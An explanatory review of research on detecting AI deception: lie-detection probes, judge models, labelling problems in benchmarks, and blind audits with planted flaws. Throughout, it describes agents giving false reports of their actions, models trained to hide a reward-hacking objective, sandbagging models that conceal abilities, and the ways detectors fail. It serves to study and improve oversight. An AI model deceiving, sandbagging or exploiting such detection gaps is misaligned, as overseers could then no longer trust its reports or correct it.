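In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and used a judge model to compare each agent's report with the record of its actions. A probe for false reports had an AUROC of 0.979.

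| False alarm rate per turn | False reports detected |
|---|---|
| **1%** | 7 of 37 |
| **2%** | 21 of 37 |
| **5%** | 37 of 37 |

Recall is measured per task, but the false alarm rate is measured per turn. Tasks averaged 16 turns, so more than 1% of honest tasks could raise an alarm at the strictest setting. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini models, so the probe measured how one model represents another's behaviour, not what happened inside the model that wrote the false report.

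### One deceptive response in 10,000

Even low error rates can be inadequate when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million responses, we would expect the detector to catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **100 deceptive responses** | 95 | 5 |
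| **999,900 honest responses** | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, so an alarm alone is poor evidence that a particular response is deceptive. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding the 95 deceptive responses takes about 840 hours. The detector is still useful for deciding which responses to check, since a response that raises an alarm is about 94 times as likely to be deceptive as a random one.

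For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500. To be 95% confident that the rate is below even one in 10,000, a tester would need to run the detector on about 30,000 responses known to be honest and get no false alarms.

### The labelling problem

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack test examples they can label with confidence. They focus on *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

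One difficulty in testing deception detectors is telling strategy from reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anybody called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to vary the evidence the model has about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

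Role-play can also cause false positives. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents after a possible breach, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would label the reply dishonest, though an actor speaking the same line would not be lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI researcher.

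The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Labels often rest on the assumption that a model under pressure still believes what it said when asked neutrally. But when a prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get a different answer from Gemini. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief, in which case the answer "I am Qwen" was honest.

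They consider five workarounds, and find all of them useful but none sufficient.

| Workaround | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| **Detect any statement the model believes to be false** | Somebody still has to establish what the model believes |
| **Take labels from the model's written reasoning** | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets labelled honest |
| **Fine-tune a model to hold a known belief** | Checking whether the training worked is as hard as before |
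| **Study deception in realistic tasks** | There are more possible explanations for what looks like deception |
| **Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise** | Nobody can check this without strategic examples |

Measuring a detector's recall for strategic deception requires responses known to be deceptive, and measuring its false alarm rate requires responses known to be honest. Smith and colleagues think getting trusted examples of both is difficult but not hopeless, and they are particularly optimistic about studying agents in complex environments. Zhang and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by asking only whether an agent's report matches its actions, so their error rates apply to misleading reports whether or not the agent misled strategically.

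Cooney and colleagues add that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that some method can detect, so recall on it may be higher than on lies in general. In their experiments, they checked what the models believed by looking at the models' written reasoning. The best detector, a language model that read the same reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 82%. They attribute part of its success to its access to the reasoning used in the belief check.

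### How wrong labels make a perfect detector look faulty

Cooney and colleagues also reviewed a published dataset of multiple-choice answers in which a model had supposedly lied to avoid helping with something harmful. A second model disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on supposedly honest answers. If every disagreement reveals a wrong label, a perfect detector would be scored as missing 34% of the lies and falsely flagging 13% of the honest answers.

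- It raises no alarm on the 34% of "lies" that are honest, so its measured recall is 66%.
- It raises an alarm on the 13% of "honest" answers that are lies, so its measured false alarm rate is 13%.
- Its balanced accuracy is (66% + 87%) / 2, or 76.5%, although it made no mistakes.

The real distortion is probably smaller because the second model makes mistakes too and an error in the answer key doesn't always change whether the first model lied. But even small label errors matter when deception is rare. If one in 1,000 "honest" labels is wrong, a perfect detector appears to have a false alarm rate of 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% that a tester might want to demonstrate.

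Some labels are doubtful because of the definition behind them. EleutherAI, a research group, gives an example from the benchmark Liars' Bench, which defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. In the example, the model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, although the reply deceives nobody. If a detector of deceptive intent correctly ignored the reply, the benchmark would count that as a false negative.

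### Detectors on new kinds of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 responses in 12 settings. They asked models a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed the resulting labels and changed about 25% of them. A detector that matched every revised label would have scored only about 75% against the originals.

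They then fine-tuned models to answer whether a response was a lie, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the model without any training. Combining more types in the training data didn't help. The detectors did best on new lies that superficially resembled the old ones. For example, training on models that denied one ability helped detect models that hid their skill at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

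These detectors are fine-tuned language models, not probes, so their failure is not evidence against any particular direction. Hopkins and colleagues say that methods based on internal representations may do better. The main risk that also applies to probes is testing a detector only on the kinds of lie it was trained on. Anyone who did that here would have reported 0.95 and expected similar results on other lies. Uncertainty about labels also affects probes, since they need labelled examples too.

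Aletheia's Quest, a competition held in July 2026, provides more direct evidence about probes. In it, 19 teams tried to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, which competed, later tested five linear probes on a wide range of datasets. Each worked very well on some datasets but ranked lies as more honest than true statements on at least one new dataset. One of the organisers' baseline probes also showed the threshold problem, with an AUROC of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of only 63.5% on one model and dataset.

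Access to the models' activations helped surprisingly little. On the validation data, EleutherAI's best entry had an AUROC of 0.945 with access and 0.926 without it, while the winning scores were about 0.97 and 0.95, respectively. EleutherAI's entry relied mostly on a second language model as a judge, and used a probe only for conversations that involved tools and contained no factual claim to check.

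However, the judge's success may not extend to lies about a model's goals. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI gave three judges 120 conversations in which the model always gave the same reply, that it didn't know the answer. The reply was false in half of them, because the model had answered those questions correctly in earlier trials. The judges still achieved an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge of trivia to guess which questions the other model could answer. That wouldn't help a judge detect a hidden goal, because there is no reason to expect the judge to have the same goal.

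If one probe can't detect every kind of lie, a developer could use several narrow ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that matching probes to types of deception raised the AUC on one dataset of known facts from 0.374 to 0.697. The explanation behind a narrow probe, such as "this direction represents lies about known facts", is also narrower and easier to test. But the developer has to know which types to expect, and each extra probe can add false alarms.

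### Blind audits with planted flaws

An audit tests whether anything is wrong with a model as a whole, so the auditor can combine many tools. In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In an early exercise, described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in its reward signal and conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective.

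This is encouraging, but every team examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would suspect a harmless one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added decoys to measure that error. The auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. The other three were harmless decoys that the opposing team had trained to have odd habits, to confuse the auditors.

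In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models, so they judged only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues consider them more promising than the transcripts and prompts. But the odd habits also caused the probes to raise false alarms, and the auditors found the scores hard to interpret and calibrate.

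In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training improved some harmless models too, and the auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this training to remove possible sandbagging, since a developer can do that without first identifying the sandbaggers. They later got promising results from sparse autoencoders and other probes, but they already knew which models were sandbagging when they ran those tests.

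With so few models and one team of auditors, the exercise can't provide reliable error rates. There is also some doubt about what the deception probes should have detected. Cooney and colleagues quote Taylor and colleagues' view that the sandbaggers probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging. If so, a probe could correctly classify one of these models as not deceptive and still fail the audit.

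Auditors also need to know how an unmodified model behaves. Cooney and colleagues put 22 questions about its objectives and training to the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B. It falsely confessed on four, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. An auditor who questioned only a suspect model could mistake the same answer for evidence of a hidden objective.

Researchers often evaluate a tool by comparing an AI auditor that has it with one that doesn't. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results can depend heavily on how researchers planted the flaw the auditor is meant to find, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

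### What the absence of an alarm is worth

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they will be one useful audit tool among many. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a certain goal", which a developer could use in a safety case.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal and will lie about it. The developer asks about the goal once, using a detector with a 1% false alarm rate. The table uses three values for recall: the 95% from the rare-event example, the corrected result for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, and the rough estimate for the same probe on models fine-tuned to hide something.

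| Recall | Chance of a hidden goal after no alarm | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 0.6% | 91% |
| **73%** | 2.9% | 89% |
| **5%** | 9.6% | 36% |

With a recall of 5%, the absence of an alarm barely changes the developer's estimate, but an alarm still more than triples it. A weak detector can therefore justify an investigation but not support a claim of safety. To use the first or second row in a safety case, the developer would need evidence that recall is as high on this model's lies as on the test lies. Cooney and colleagues say this is hard to show because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test, and because researchers who build test models have far fewer resources than the companies that train the most advanced ones. They conclude that the strong hope is well beyond current methods, while the weak one remains plausible.

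The figures for alarms depend just as much on the false alarm rate, which harmless quirks might have raised for some of the decoys. If quirks raised it from 1% to 20% on a particular model, an alarm from the detector with 73% recall would imply a 29% chance of a hidden goal instead of 89%. With 5% recall, an alarm would lower the estimate to about 3%, because the detector would be more likely to flag a harmless model than a deceptive one.
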